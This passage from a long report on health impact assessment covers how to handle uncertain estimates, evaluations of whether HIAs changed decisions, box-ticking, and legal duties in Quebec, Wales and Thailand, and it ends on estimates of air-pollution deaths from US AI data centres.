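| 0.05 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.10 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
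| 0.15 | 9.6 | 17.0 |

In this example, the pollution estimate affects the number of estimated deaths more than the choice of study does. Moving from the bottom row to the top cuts the estimate by two thirds, while switching to the low β cuts it by less than half. The team would do better to spend its remaining time on the pollution model than on reading more epidemiology.

The table also overstates the likely spread, because the result would be 3 or 17 deaths only if both inputs were at their extremes. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by picking a value for each input at random from a range of plausible values, calculating the result, and repeating the process thousands of times. If every value between the extremes in the table were equally likely, the average would be about 9 deaths, and 95% of the results would fall between about 4 and 15.

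According to Resources for the Future, EPA's past analyses presented the estimates from two key studies of fine particles separately, and EPA warned against averaging them because nobody knew which was more likely to be right. A simulation that treats every value between the two estimates as equally likely gives a neater interval, but it makes a large assumption about that unresolved question. EPA's more detailed program, BenMAP, produces full distributions of results, but DYNAMO-HIA has no built-in way to do so. Lhachimi and colleagues explain that the extra data are hard to obtain.

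The formula itself can also be uncertain. For fine particles, it is unclear whether there is a level below which they do no harm. When EPA consulted 12 experts, 11 saw too little evidence of such a level for the population as a whole, and the twelfth put the chance of one at 50%. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Some studies suggest that each microgram does more harm in cleaner air, and COMEAP (2025) reviewed this question because the answer affects estimates of the benefits of cleaner air. A team can run the calculation with each version of the curve, but it can't use simulation to determine which version is right.

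These forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. The health effects may take decades to appear, and if a council changes its plan because of an assessment, the forecast for the original plan can't be tested. Lhachimi and colleagues therefore prefer to call a model's output a "projection" of what would happen under stated assumptions.

### Effects without a usable formula

For many pathways nobody has estimated a function that a team could trust. The team can still rate each effect by its direction, likelihood and severity, and say who would bear it. For the bus service, the ratings might be:

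| Effect | Direction | Likelihood | Severity | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hospital appointments | Harm | Probable | High, if diagnosis comes late | Patients without a car |
| Isolation | Harm | Probable | Moderate | Older people living alone |
| More exhaust fumes | Harm | Very likely | Very low | Residents of the main road |
| More walking | Benefit | Possible | Low | Fitter passengers |

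The table keeps these effects separate, whereas a net score would combine them. The fumes are the most certain effect and the least important. The benefit of walking goes to people who could manage without the bus, so it cannot make up for the harm to people who depend on it.

Ratings are easier to check if the team defines its terms first. For example, "high" might mean death, permanent disability or a long stay in hospital, and "probable" might mean a better than even chance. The strength of the evidence also needs its own column or a note, and the Brexit grades had neither.

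A team can often put a number on part of a pathway. It may be unable to calculate how many cancers doctors would find late, but it can ask the hospital how many patients come by bus. Telling a councillor that about 400 appointments a year depend on the route is useful and doesn't require a relative risk. Inventing a relative risk to estimate the number of late diagnoses would be misleading.

The *Systematic Literature Review of Health Impact Assessments in Low and Middle-Income Countries* covered 57 studies from 1997 to 2018 and classed 41 of them (72%) as quantitative, 8 as qualitative and 8 as mixed. But only 30% of the studies defined HIA or clearly described its stages, so many were probably modelling studies that the reviewers counted as HIAs. The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often health departments quantify effects in their everyday work.

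### Do numbers help?

Supporters of quantification argue that decision-makers respond to numbers. Mueller and colleagues write that decision-makers commonly give more weight to effects they can measure, and that qualitative assessments are more open to selective reporting. Numbers also make it possible to compare health effects with costs. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it promised in the first paragraph of its press release up to 4,500 fewer early deaths and as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

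There is little evidence that quantifying health effects changes decision-makers' minds, though. *Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments* (Dannenberg, 2016) compared five evaluations covering about 200 HIAs. Only one, from 2006, listed quantifying impacts as a success factor, and it drew on documents and an email survey of ten people. All five identified stakeholder involvement as valuable. A good estimate may still help make a recommendation convincing, but these findings give a team little reason to put modelling ahead of talking to the people who will decide.

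Critics worry that assessments will neglect effects that cannot be quantified. COBRA, for example, leaves out changes in lung function because they are difficult to value in money, according to its manual. Mueller and colleagues see the same risk in comparative risk assessment, which can include only risk factors that someone has already quantified. The bus assessment would give a precise figure for the effect of exhaust fumes but describe isolation only in text. A busy councillor may remember the figure rather than the description, even if the figure is as small as 0.02 deaths a year.

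Agencies can also reject an estimate because it looks more precise than it is. On 12 January 2026, EPA announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency argued that its earlier analyses had given the public a "false sense of precision". It said it would keep quantifying emissions but would not put a dollar value on their effects until it had enough confidence in the models.

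Resources for the Future replied that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity analyses for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. It also pointed out that EPA still reported the costs to industry in dollars, although those are uncertain too, and discussed their uncertainty in only six lines. This seems the stronger argument. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range, but leaving out the benefits while keeping the costs makes the benefits look like zero.

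Researchers outside EPA have continued this work. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the health cost of repealing US standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. Two of its three authors, Neal Fann and Bryan Hubbell, had helped with COBRA when they worked at EPA.

An assessment team faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it can calculate one effect but only describe another. Under EPA's own economic guidelines, which Resources for the Future quotes, analysts should not leave out an important benefit or cost just because they cannot express it in dollars. For the bus service, that means listing the isolation in the same summary table as the fumes and ranking both by how much they matter to the people affected.

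## Has health impact assessment changed decisions?

Evaluators in Europe, the United States, Australia and New Zealand have all found HIAs that changed a decision, but they disagree about how many did, and most of the changes were modest. Dannenberg searched for English-language reports that traced the effects of multiple HIAs and found eight. He excluded two that were unpublished and one that was still in progress. The remaining five list 220 assessments, but ten appear in both American evaluations and eight of the European cases were not strictly HIAs, so the five cover about 200 distinct HIAs. Dannenberg also helped write two of the five, so his synthesis is a less independent check on them.

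### How the evaluators worked

Two of the five teams worked mainly from documents. Davenport, Mathers and Parry (2006) read 88 case studies, nearly all European, and added a small email survey. Rhodus, Fulk and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 HIAs for EPA in *A Review of Health Impact Assessments in the U.S.* They included every HIA they could find on transport, housing and other buildings, land use, or waste, then searched the internet for evidence of what happened afterwards.

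The other three teams relied more on interviews. Wismar, Blau and colleagues (2007) coordinated 17 European case studies for *The Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessment*, with three to six interviews for each. They asked local researchers to pick cases with some potential to be effective, to test the claim that HIA never works. Haigh, Baum and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of health impact assessment in influencing decision-making*, surveyed the practitioners behind 48 of the 55 Australian and New Zealand HIAs mentioned earlier and interviewed 33 people about 11 of them.

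Bourcier and colleagues interviewed 166 people to evaluate 23 American HIAs. This is probably the strongest design of the five, because 47 of the interviewees were decision-makers, who are in the best position to know what influenced them. But the sample favoured successful HIAs, since experts had suggested 13 of the 27 candidates because they thought parts of those HIAs had worked. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which commissioned the evaluation, had also paid for 14 of the 23 HIAs.

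### Four categories of effectiveness

Wismar and colleagues sorted the effects of an HIA into four categories, which later evaluators borrowed:

- **Direct effectiveness:** the decision-maker changed, postponed or dropped the proposal because of the HIA.
- **General effectiveness:** the decision-maker took proper account of the findings but left the proposal as it was.
- **Opportunistic effectiveness:** the decision favoured health but would have done so anyway, and someone commissioned the HIA to support a choice they already preferred.
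- **No effectiveness:** the decision-maker ignored or dismissed the HIA.

If the council in the bus example kept a Tuesday service because of the HIA, that would be direct effectiveness. If councillors read the report but still cut the route, and explained why the budget had to come first, that would be general effectiveness. If they had already decided to save the bus and wanted a report to justify that decision, that would be opportunistic effectiveness.

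Haigh and colleagues found these categories hard to apply because a typical HIA fitted several. A council might adopt one recommendation, debate a few and ignore the rest. The researchers gave each HIA the highest category it reached, so a single adopted recommendation was enough for "direct". They conceded that forcing yes-or-no answers made some choices arbitrary. For example, they put the HIA of a health promotion plan under "no effectiveness" because the practitioner thought managers had buried it, although the same practitioner said the HIA had made people think more about equity, which sounds like "general effectiveness".

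The opportunistic category is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what the decision-maker would have done without the HIA. Haigh and colleagues put only 3 of their 48 HIAs in it. But when they asked practitioners whether the same changes would have happened anyway, 10 of 43 said yes, so at least seven of those ten HIAs must be in other categories. If all seven were in the direct group, removing them would reduce the number of direct effects from 31 to 24, half the sample.

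### How often decisions changed

Three of the evaluations allow a count of direct effects:

| Evaluation | HIAs with a direct effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodus and colleagues, United States | 30 of 81 | Internet searches |
| Haigh and colleagues, Australia and New Zealand | 31 of 48 | Questionnaires and interviews, mostly with the HIAs' own practitioners |
| Bourcier and colleagues, United States | 11 of 23 | Interviews with practitioners, decision-makers and community members |

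Rhodus and colleagues could trace what happened after only 50 of their 81 HIAs. They rated 30 of those 50 (60%) as having a direct effect, 16 as having a general effect, one as having an opportunistic effect and three as having no effect. The share of all 81 that directly changed a decision could therefore be anywhere from 37%, if none of the untraced HIAs did, to 75%, if all of them did. This range assumes that the ratings are right, but the reviewers themselves called them subjective.

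The highest figure comes from a survey in Australia and New Zealand, where 29 people, 91% of those who answered the question, reported an effect on the decision. Their HIAs made up only 60% of those in the survey, and most were judging their own work. Haigh and colleagues warned that practitioners may never finish or report their less successful HIAs, which would bias the sample towards "the winners".

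American practitioners were less positive when Bourcier and colleagues surveyed 144 of them online. Of these, 87% included influence on decisions among the most important results they expected from an HIA, but only 19% reported it as a success they had seen. More (35%) had seen an HIA contribute to partnerships between sectors. The gap between expected and reported influence is wide, although the two questions may not have been strictly comparable.

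These results suggest that between a third and two thirds of the HIAs studied changed something about a decision. The share among all HIAs is probably lower, because three of the five teams deliberately included cases that looked promising.

Changes that would count as direct effects also varied widely in size. In Germany, an environmental assessment with a health component led to a ban on night flights at the planned Berlin Brandenburg airport. Wismar and colleagues thought the ban might leave the airport too big for its traffic. An HIA of a Lithuanian seaport led to some extra noise protection but barely changed the core of the plan.

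### Good assessments and influential ones

Rhodus and colleagues also checked each HIA against a list of minimum elements that North American practitioners had agreed on, such as consulting stakeholders and describing people's current health. Only 13 of the 81 met them all. The most common failing was in judging how large, likely, lasting or unevenly spread the effects would be, and 57 HIAs had it. The monitoring plan was missing or inadequate in 52, so at least 28 had both faults.

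Thirty HIAs changed a decision but only 13 met the standard, so at least 17 of those that changed a decision fell short of it. The reviewers chose five HIAs as models of good practice, but did not rate the effect of any of them as clearly direct. They could not trace the effect of three and rated the effect of the other two as general, though they thought one of those two had probably changed the decision as well.

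One of the three untraced models was an HIA of the Atlanta BeltLine, a redevelopment of parks and transit. According to Dannenberg, it led to a public health professional joining the project's advisory board, so the internet searches evidently missed some effects.

Larger assessments were not clearly more likely to change decisions. The reviewers rated 6 of 17 comprehensive HIAs as having changed a decision, compared with 14 of 31 intermediate ones and 7 of 23 rapid ones. These numbers are too small to rank the three types, but they are no reason for a team with only a few weeks to assume that its work will be ignored.

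Direct effects were more common among housing HIAs (10 of 17) than transport HIAs (4 of 21). Much of this difference may be because the reviewers could not trace the outcomes of 11 transport HIAs, compared with three housing HIAs.

### Two proposals that did not go ahead

In 2005 Massachusetts was considering changes to its Rental Voucher Program, which helps low-income families who might otherwise become homeless. Community Commons' *Massachusetts Rental Voucher Program* reports that researchers assessed how time limits, work requirements, eligibility rules and tenants' rent contributions would affect children's health. They considered effects through food security and through hazards in poor housing, such as lead paint and mould. According to a German-language summary from GÖG, Austria's public health institute, the researchers also found that policies that increase homelessness harm children's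 education and so raise the state's costs.

The researchers submitted their report and testified at the legislative hearings, and Community Commons calls their evidence "crucial" to the state's decision. Dannenberg lists this HIA as one of two that found adverse effects and helped to stop a proposal. Rhodus and colleagues found that 7 of their 30 direct successes had needed testimony or lobbying beyond the usual reporting.

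In the other proposal, a company wanted a special permit to build a plant in New Mexico that would collect waste, pick out the recyclables and sell them. The site was close to homes and an elementary school. Residents worried about childhood asthma, and they distrusted the company after learning that waste might come from cities up to two hours away.

In the rapid HIA summarised in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mountain View Material Recovery Facility* (2011), the assessors expected 826 to 2,684 more heavy trucks on the road to the plant, with more crashes, diesel fumes and noise. The plant would create 90 to 120 jobs, but nothing in the plan ensured that local people could get them. They recommended that the county refuse the permit, and the plant did not go ahead. The high estimate of truck traffic was more than three times the low one, but both supported the same recommendation.

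Such outcomes are rare. In the 17 European cases, no project was withdrawn because of the HIA, and none of the practitioners in Australia and New Zealand reported a decision being revoked or postponed. The two American proposals were also relatively easy to stop, since Massachusetts could keep its existing rules and the county only had to refuse a permit. The Lithuanian HIA, by contrast, came late, and Wismar and colleagues note that sponsors are unlikely to drop or drastically alter a plan after investing heavily in it and building political alliances around it. An AI developer that has just spent months training a model would be in much the same position.

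Successful HIAs more often change part of a proposal. During the redevelopment of King's Cross in London, the local health authority used evidence from an HIA at the planning inquiry, and the planners refused to allow round-the-clock work. The refusal mainly helped residents of an estate beside the site, who were among the poorest people in the area. The HIA also led to changes in emergency planning, and the redevelopment went ahead.

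In Clark County, Washington, the authorities fully adopted eight of the 11 recommendations in an HIA of a cycling and walking plan, and partly adopted the other three. They added health and equity to the criteria for choosing which projects to build. These figures come from the county health department, which carried out the HIA.

### Effects beyond the decision

Bourcier and colleagues found that 17 of their 23 HIAs had created or strengthened working relationships, usually between health departments and other agencies. In 14, an agency outside the health sector had added health objectives to its other plans or programmes. One county's health and planning departments now share a member of staff, and a federal official said he asks about health analysis whenever he is involved in a new plan.

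These effects could outlast any single decision, but they are easy to overstate. For example, 40 of the 48 practitioners surveyed by Haigh and colleagues said that decision-makers were more aware of HIA afterwards. That could mean only that the decision-makers had heard of the method, and doesn't show that they gave health more weight in later decisions.

### Conditions linked to influence

Dannenberg counted how many of the five evaluations linked each condition to success. The examples below come from Wismar and colleagues, Bourcier and colleagues, and the 2015 paper by Haigh and colleagues.

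| Condition | Evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders take part | 5 | A council in Northern Ireland put suggestions from community workshops into its air quality plan |
| The HIA is early enough | 4 | A Hungarian pilot on access for disabled people finished a year after the law took effect, and had no influence on it |
| Decision-makers are involved and supportive | 3 | A planner valued having a councillor on the team who could warn that a phrase would put colleagues off |
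| Recommendations are clear and feasible | 3 | An American practitioner warned against proposing measures that a policymaker has no legal way to carry out |
| The team has the right skills | 3 | One team leader phoned stakeholders individually after meetings |
| Laws, policies or institutions support HIA | 3 | Wales has a unit that helps others carry out HIAs |
| Findings suit the audience | 3 | One practitioner's advice was to "say it 10 times, in 10 different ways" |

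None of these conditions guarantees success, and the evidence for them comes mostly from people who took part in HIAs that had gone fairly well. Without a comparable group of failed HIAs, nobody can tell whether those teams involved decision-makers just as closely.

Timing matters less than guides suggest, because some late HIAs still changed how authorities carried out a decision. Haigh and colleagues found that effective teams often made their own opportunities, which the researchers call "proactive positioning". In one case, a senior housing official planned to make an HIA the first item on the checklist for every new regeneration project.

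Speed was still a common problem. Fast decisions or changes of political administration caused difficulties in 8 of the 23 HIAs that Bourcier and colleagues studied, and in 19 the team had underestimated the work.

Davenport and her co-authors warned that involving decision-makers could also compromise an assessor's independence. They found that HIAs were more effective when the topic was uncontroversial and the recommendations fitted other political aims. If so, HIAs have the most influence when decision-makers have little reason to resist them, and some recorded successes may be closer to opportunistic than direct.

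### Whether anyone became healthier

A changed decision improves health only if the assessors were right about the effects and someone carries out the change properly. Dannenberg found no evaluation that had measured the results. The closest was a class exercise in which students predicted how a new supermarket would change people's diets. None of the five evaluations documented a reduction in health inequalities, although equity is one of HIA's founding values.

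Wismar and colleagues deliberately left health outcomes out of their study. Illness can take years to develop, people move in and out of an area, and many other things affect their health in the meantime. Researchers also rarely have a comparison group, such as a site similar to King's Cross where builders worked through the night.

Assessors could at least track intermediate steps, such as how far people walk or how many families lose their homes, but many make no plans to do so. The researchers in Massachusetts advised the state to collect data on families in the voucher programme. According to GÖG, their report does not mention any evaluation of the HIA itself.

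### Decisions made by companies

Most of the HIAs in these evaluations informed a public body, such as a council, a legislature or a transport agency, whereas a private developer usually decides whether to release an AI model. Dannenberg found little information about the methods or effects of HIAs in the private sector. Companies may also carry out HIAs for internal use that evaluators never see.

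One of the European cases did concern a company's own decision. A Spanish firm used an HIA to plan a smoke-free workplace policy. It surveyed its employees, included a range of them in the group that drafted the policy, and gave them the power to veto it. Their views shaped the final rules, which applied equally to every type of job. Wismar and colleagues report that managers considered this participation essential to carrying out the policy. The firm needed its staff to comply and could ask all of them, whereas someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot may have no contact with its developer.

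## When does it become box-ticking, and does a legal duty help?

Not every company has the Spanish firm's reasons to listen. A proponent, the organisation that wants a project to go ahead, may need an assessment only to get a permit or a loan. The assessment can then become box-ticking, done to complete the file with no real chance of changing the decision.

### Signs that an outsider can check

Motives are hard to prove, but box-ticking has four signs that usually leave a paper trail:

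- The assessment starts after the decision is settled. An outsider can compare the date of the scoping report with the dates of contracts, loans and building work.
- The proponent commissions the assessment and controls what goes into it. The documents may show who hired the authors, who could edit the drafts, and whether the proponent ruled out any subjects.
- Nobody has to answer the recommendations. If somebody did, there would be a published reply to each one, with reasons for any refusal.
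- Nobody monitors the result. Real monitoring needs a named person with a budget and access to data.

A single sign of box-ticking is weak evidence on its own. The Spanish firm commissioned its own HIA and still let it shape the policy. Poor quality does not prove box-ticking either, since most of the American HIAs that Rhodus and colleagues credited with changing a decision fell short of minimum standards.

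English planning shows how a requirement can produce assessments without anyone checking their effect. About 38% of local plans, the documents in which councils set rules for new building, require HIAs, according to The Developer. The same article reports "many stories" of HIAs that were little more than a tick-box exercise. *Health for development decision making*, from the British urban development research programme TRUUD, found that where a plan had a measure for monitoring HIAs at all, it usually counted how many developers submitted. A council could score well on that measure even if the HIAs changed no designs.

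### An oil pipeline in Chad and Cameroon

In the 1990s Exxon and other oil companies planned about 300 wells in southern Chad and a 1,000-kilometre pipeline through Cameroon to the sea. The companies and the two governments asked the World Bank for a loan towards the $3.5 billion project. The Bank required the governments to hire an outside panel of experts to review the environmental assessment, which also covered health. Jobin describes what followed in *Health and equity impacts of a large oil project in Africa*. He was the panel's public health engineer, so this is one side's account, though much of it concerns dates, contracts and staffing that others could check.

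Consultants working for the consortium wrote both the assessment and the plan for managing the effects. The panel could only comment, and the governments, the Bank and the consortium were free to ignore it. At their first meeting with the panel, the consortium's planners said that greenhouse gas emissions were not open for discussion and that they would collect no field data on health. This left a serious gap, because nobody had systematically estimated how common HIV was near the oilfields, and the figure for the nearby regional capital, 1.6%, dated from 1989.

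The panel made rough estimates to rank the risks. Even with the planned precautions, it expected about two deaths a year from traffic accidents, three from malaria and, eventually, more than 100 from AIDS. Many of the trucks carrying pipe would start from the port of Douala, where 17% of truckers had HIV in 1997, and drivers would spend about three nights on the road. The panel proposed a relay, in which each driver would pull a trailer for one stage and then go home to sleep. The consortium accepted the idea in principle, but its trucking contractors never adopted it. The panel also wanted workers with HIV to receive treatment before they dispersed across central Africa, but neither the consortium nor the governments provided it.

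Chad and Cameroon were supposed to have monitors in the field when construction began in October 2000, but the monitors arrived about a year late. Chad let the panel members' contracts lapse for months at a time and did not renew them once the loan went through. When a separate compliance group confirmed the need to monitor HIV transmission, Cameroon rebuffed it.

Three of the four signs were therefore present. The exception was timing, since the panel issued its first review in December 1996, three years before the loan and almost four before construction. The early start was of limited use, though, because everyone could ignore the panel.

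The process did lead the consortium to change parts of the route near undisturbed areas in Cameroon, follow the panel's advice on resettlement and compensation, and expand its safe-sex programme. Five workers died in the first two years of construction, fewer than the panel had expected. Diagnosed malaria cases fell from 1,400 in one quarter of 2001 to 37 in a quarter of 2002, but much of the fall was probably seasonal, because the earlier quarter followed the rains and the later one came at the end of the dry season.

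### The early critics

Some critics thought that even a well-run HIA could not do all that was claimed for it. Parry and Stevens (2001), in *Prospective health impact assessment*, called the method "excessively subjective" and "subject to political drivers". They doubted that assessors could reliably predict the size of an effect, or even whether it would be good or bad. Published HIAs often failed to explain how assessors had searched for evidence or chosen whom to interview. Several British teams had published forecasts, but none had reported checking later whether the forecasts were right.

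Parry and Stevens were also wary of consultation. Informed people can be confidently wrong, as when experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Politicians can also use a consultation to pass responsibility for an unpopular decision to the community. They proposed a one-day "mini" HIA as the default, based on existing information and a single meeting. They would have kept full assessments for cases where a team could do the work rigorously and check its predictions afterwards, and would have dropped everything in between. They admitted they had no empirical evidence that the mini HIA would give better value.

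John Kemm's *Perspectives on health impact assessment* sets a lower standard, arguing that an HIA can only reduce uncertainty and inform a decision-maker's judgement. That is fair for a team that wants to know whether a road will isolate elderly residents, but less convincing for a team that publishes a figure for deaths. Fifteen years after Parry and Stevens wrote, Dannenberg still could not find an evaluation that had measured health results.

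Kemm agreed that far too many HIAs arrived late or never reached the decision-maker. He thought an assessment had the best chance if decision-makers "own" it and take part throughout. But he saw a danger in letting them run it themselves, citing Jobin's experience in Chad. He also warned public health practitioners that they might find it hard to assess all the options impartially instead of campaigning for health and equity. Bias can therefore come from the assessor as well as the proponent.

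The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger was more concerned with who controls the process. Her *Assessing Health Impact Assessment* (2004) drew on a 2002 conference at Harvard with participants from ten countries, whose conclusions she and her colleagues had published in 2003. She asked who pays for an HIA, who defines the affected population, who settles disputes about quality, and whether anything happens if the decision-maker ignores the results. She saw a risk that, without good answers, HIA would become a "bureaucratic activity" instead of a way to reduce health inequalities. She also pointed out that HIA concentrates on new proposals, so it tends to miss harm from old policies and neglect.

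### Consultation in Quebec

A law can settle some of Krieger's questions in advance. Under section 54 of Quebec's Public Health Act, in force since June 2002, ministries must consult the health minister when they draft a law or regulation that could have a significant impact on health. The minister can also give advice without being asked. France Gagnon, a professor who had studied the section's first five years, described the results in the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Subcommittee on Population Health* (2007).

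Ministries had to consult, but the HIA itself was voluntary, and a ministry that failed to consult faced no formal sanction. Nobody had defined "significant impact", so each ministry had to interpret it. Gagnon found that economic ministries generally did not see health as their concern. Some divisions of the agriculture ministry saw a law on fish farming as economic development, another saw it as food safety, and public health officials saw it as a chance to get more omega-3 into the fish.

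The duty still gave health officials a chance to advise other ministries. The health ministry set up a network of contacts in those ministries and wrote a guide to HIA, and it handled more requests for its opinion in 2006–07. The increase suggests that ministries had begun to comply, but it does not show that they changed their drafts. Gagnon thought it was too early to look for effects on people's health.

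### The Welsh regulations

Wales tried encouragement before regulating. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to The Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* (2025) reports that a specialist unit has supported HIA there for more than 20 years, but public bodies complete only about ten standard HIAs a year, a number that has hardly changed since 2017. These figures suggest that advice and training alone do not make HIA routine. This fits the Health Development Agency's finding that English practitioners blamed the lack of screening on the absence of a legal obligation.

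From 6 April 2027 the duty will apply to 56 organisations, listed in a statement by Miles (2025), then the Welsh health secretary. They include the Welsh Ministers, councils, health boards, national parks and the National Library, but no private companies. *The Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* (Welsh Ministers, 2025) require a body that proposes a strategic decision to identify the groups the decision may affect. The body must then assess the intended effects and any unintended ones it reasonably considers likely, taking account of the wider determinants of health and of inequalities. It must also look for ways to reduce harm and increase benefits, and publish the HIA.

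Under the parent Act of 2017, the body has to take the HIA into account when it makes the decision. It does not have to follow the findings, and the regulations do not require it to reply to each recommendation. It must publish the HIA "as soon as is reasonably practicable", but not necessarily before the decision. The Welsh Government leaves each body to check the quality of its own HIAs. The only means of enforcement in the memorandum is judicial review, in which someone with a sufficient interest asks a court to decide whether the body acted lawfully.

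The government consulted on a draft and received 63 responses. Of the 54 that addressed the main proposal, 76% supported it. Respondents wanted enough flexibility to keep the work proportionate, but also warned that it could become a tick-box exercise. Ministers then narrowed the circumstances that require an HIA, simplified the rules on publication and removed an explicit duty to consult people during an HIA. Removing that duty probably makes box-ticking more likely, because evaluators have consistently linked stakeholder involvement to success.

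### What the Welsh duty will cost

The memorandum puts the cost of a standard HIA at about £5,000, including staff time, venue hire, design and translation. It expects the following costs on top of the roughly £410,000 a year that the public sector already spends on HIA:

| Who pays | 2027–28 | 2028–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh Government | £145,300 | £157,800 |
| Public Health Wales | £5,000 | £5,000 |
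| The other 54 public bodies | £247,300 | £247,300 |
| Total | £397,600 | £410,100 |

Public bodies would spend £220,000, most of their share, on 44 extra HIAs a year, raising their total from about 10 to 54. The rest is for training. The Welsh Government's share covers the ten HIAs a year it expects to carry out under the new duty, policy staff and an independent evaluation.

The estimate assumes that each body makes one strategic decision a year. This looks low, because the government's examples of strategic decisions include corporate plans, major procurement, financial planning and changes to services. At two decisions a year, the 54 bodies would need 98 extra HIAs, costing £490,000. Even that is small for a whole country's public sector. The low cost may reflect how little the law requires, since £5,000 per HIA will not pay for much new data or several years of monitoring.

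The memorandum describes the benefits without estimating their value. The evaluation is meant to examine whether the regulations meet their objectives, including better health, and whether the process becomes too bureaucratic. It will also look at whether the regulations lead public bodies to think an HIA is worth doing only when the law requires it.

### The Map Ta Phut case in Thailand

Thailand's 2007 constitution went much further. It required an environmental assessment, a health assessment and public hearings before any project that might seriously harm a community's health or environment could go ahead. The rule soon led to a court case over Map Ta Phut, the country's largest industrial estate. Nearby residents blamed its fumes for cancer and breathing problems. The National Cancer Institute had found in 2003 that the surrounding province had Thailand's highest cancer rates, although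 this alone does not show that the factories caused them.

In June 2009 villagers and an environmental group sued eight state agencies for approving 76 projects without the new procedure. An administrative court suspended all 76 on 29 September. On 2 December the Supreme Administrative Court let 11 proceed and kept the other 65 on hold, according to a US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009).

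Most of the companies had completed environmental assessments but not health assessments, because the government had not yet set up the independent body to oversee them, according to *Thai Court Halts Many New Plants In Big Industrial Zone* (Boonlai and Changplayngam, 2009). The court did not accept this as a reason to let the projects continue. According to InforMEA's summary, *Supreme Administrative Court Order No. 592/2552 concerning Case No. 586/2552* (2009), the judges held that the constitutional right already applied without further legislation. They also thought the projects might cause serious damage that would be difficult to remedy.

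The suspension lasted less than a year for most of the projects. A panel led by former prime minister Anand Panyarachun had proposed requiring the full procedure for 18 types of harmful activity, but the government cut the list to 11, according to Malini Hariharan in the chemical industry's trade press. Fugal (2010), reporting for the news agency AFP, noted that the list came out two days before the court ruled on the main case.

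On 2 September 2010 the court allowed 74 of the 76 projects to proceed and revoked the permits of the other two. Both were expansions of chemical plants, and their owners would need new environmental and health assessments to regain the permits, according to Plastemart's *Location of both suspended projects in Map Tha Phut to remain unchanged* (2010). *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in the press round-up *Thai court* (2010), expected most of the $12 billion in new projects to move forward. The villagers' lawyer promised to appeal, arguing that the court had wrongly applied the new list to projects that agencies had approved before it existed.

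The court could halt the projects because the law tied assessment to a permit. But it halted them over a missing procedure, and the government could then let most of them proceed by narrowing the list of projects that needed it.

### What happened after assessment became routine

*Investigating the effectiveness of mandatory integration of health impact assessment* (Chanchitpricha and Bond, 2017) examines how the Thai duty worked in practice. It covers the first four combined environmental and health assessments completed for power plants of the Electricity Generating Authority of Thailand, a state body. Chanchitpricha and Bond read 16 reports and interviewed people from the developer, consultancies, government bodies and campaign groups.

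The procedure is demanding on paper. A licensed consultant and the developer run three rounds of public participation, and an independent commission and the energy regulator each run another. An expert panel reviews the report, and the cabinet makes the final decision on state-owned plants. In practice, the researchers rated the assessments only partially effective on each of their four tests: procedure, changes to the project, use of resources, and whether the outcome met people's expectations. The authorities had not provided enough money or staff for the expected level of participation, good assessments or monitoring.

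One of the four reports came too late to affect whether the plant was built, because the gas-fired unit at Bang Pakong was already operating when the developer submitted it. The law had changed after officials approved the plant's original environmental assessment in March 2009, so the developer had to add a health assessment. In the two most recent cases, construction had not started when the reports were submitted. The delay may therefore have resulted mostly from the transition to the new law, but the shortage of money and staff did not.

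### Which features the cases support

In these cases, the power to halt a project has the clearest effect. Chad's expert panel spent about four years making recommendations that others could ignore, whereas the Thai courts stopped 76 projects in a day. This power can make a proponent do an assessment, but it doesn't guarantee a good one, as the power plants show.

Independence also matters, but only if it comes with some authority. The panel in Chad was independent of the oil companies, but the companies' consultants wrote the assessment and decided what data to collect. It would probably be better to give the writing and the budget to someone else. *Considering health and health disparities during state policy formulation* (Pollack Porter, Lindberg and McInnis-Simoncelli, 2019) describes a similar arrangement for legislation in Washington State, where a 2006 statute has the Board of Health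 review the likely health effects of bills and budget decisions. Decision-makers can still help set the scope, which preserves some of the "ownership" that Kemm thought an HIA needs.

Bang Pakong shows that an assessment must start early if the question is whether to build at all, but the pipeline shows that an early start is not enough. The case for a duty to respond rests more on inference, because neither the Welsh nor the Quebec law requires anyone to answer each recommendation. Such a duty might have helped in Chad, where the consortium accepted the truck relay in principle and then let the idea drop. A written reply with a date and a responsible manager would have made it harder to drop the idea unnoticed.

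Of the three laws, only Thailand's applied directly to private companies' projects. The companies needed permits to operate, and the court could take those permits away.

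## What has been found about the pollution from AI data centres?

Air pollution is the only effect of AI for which researchers have calculated every step from emissions to illness, deaths and cost. Data centres use a lot of electricity, much of it from burning gas or coal, and epidemiologists had already worked out how fine particles affect death rates. The studies cover the assessment step of an HIA but mostly leave out the other steps, such as consulting the people affected.

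### The estimate for the whole United States

Han and colleagues, a team from three American universities, estimated the harm from every data centre in the mainland United States. They worked in three stages:

1. **Electricity.** They divided data centres' electricity use among the 14 regions of the US grid.
2. **Emissions.** If data centres used 5% of a region's electricity, the team attributed 5% of the region's power-plant emissions to them. It then added the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts, and assumed that these emit 10% of what their permits allow. In Virginia, the actual figure in 2023 was about 7%.
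3. **Dispersion and illness.** They entered the emissions into COBRA to get the deaths, illnesses and costs in each county.

| Year and scenario | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Deaths (low to high) | Health cost | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 (320 to 546) | $6.7 billion | $47 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 (529 to 880) | $11.7 billion | $79 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 (947 to 1,576) | $20.9 billion | $142 |

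The lowest estimate of deaths under high growth is above the highest estimate under low growth, so the forecast depends more on how much electricity data centres will use than on which study of fine particles is right.

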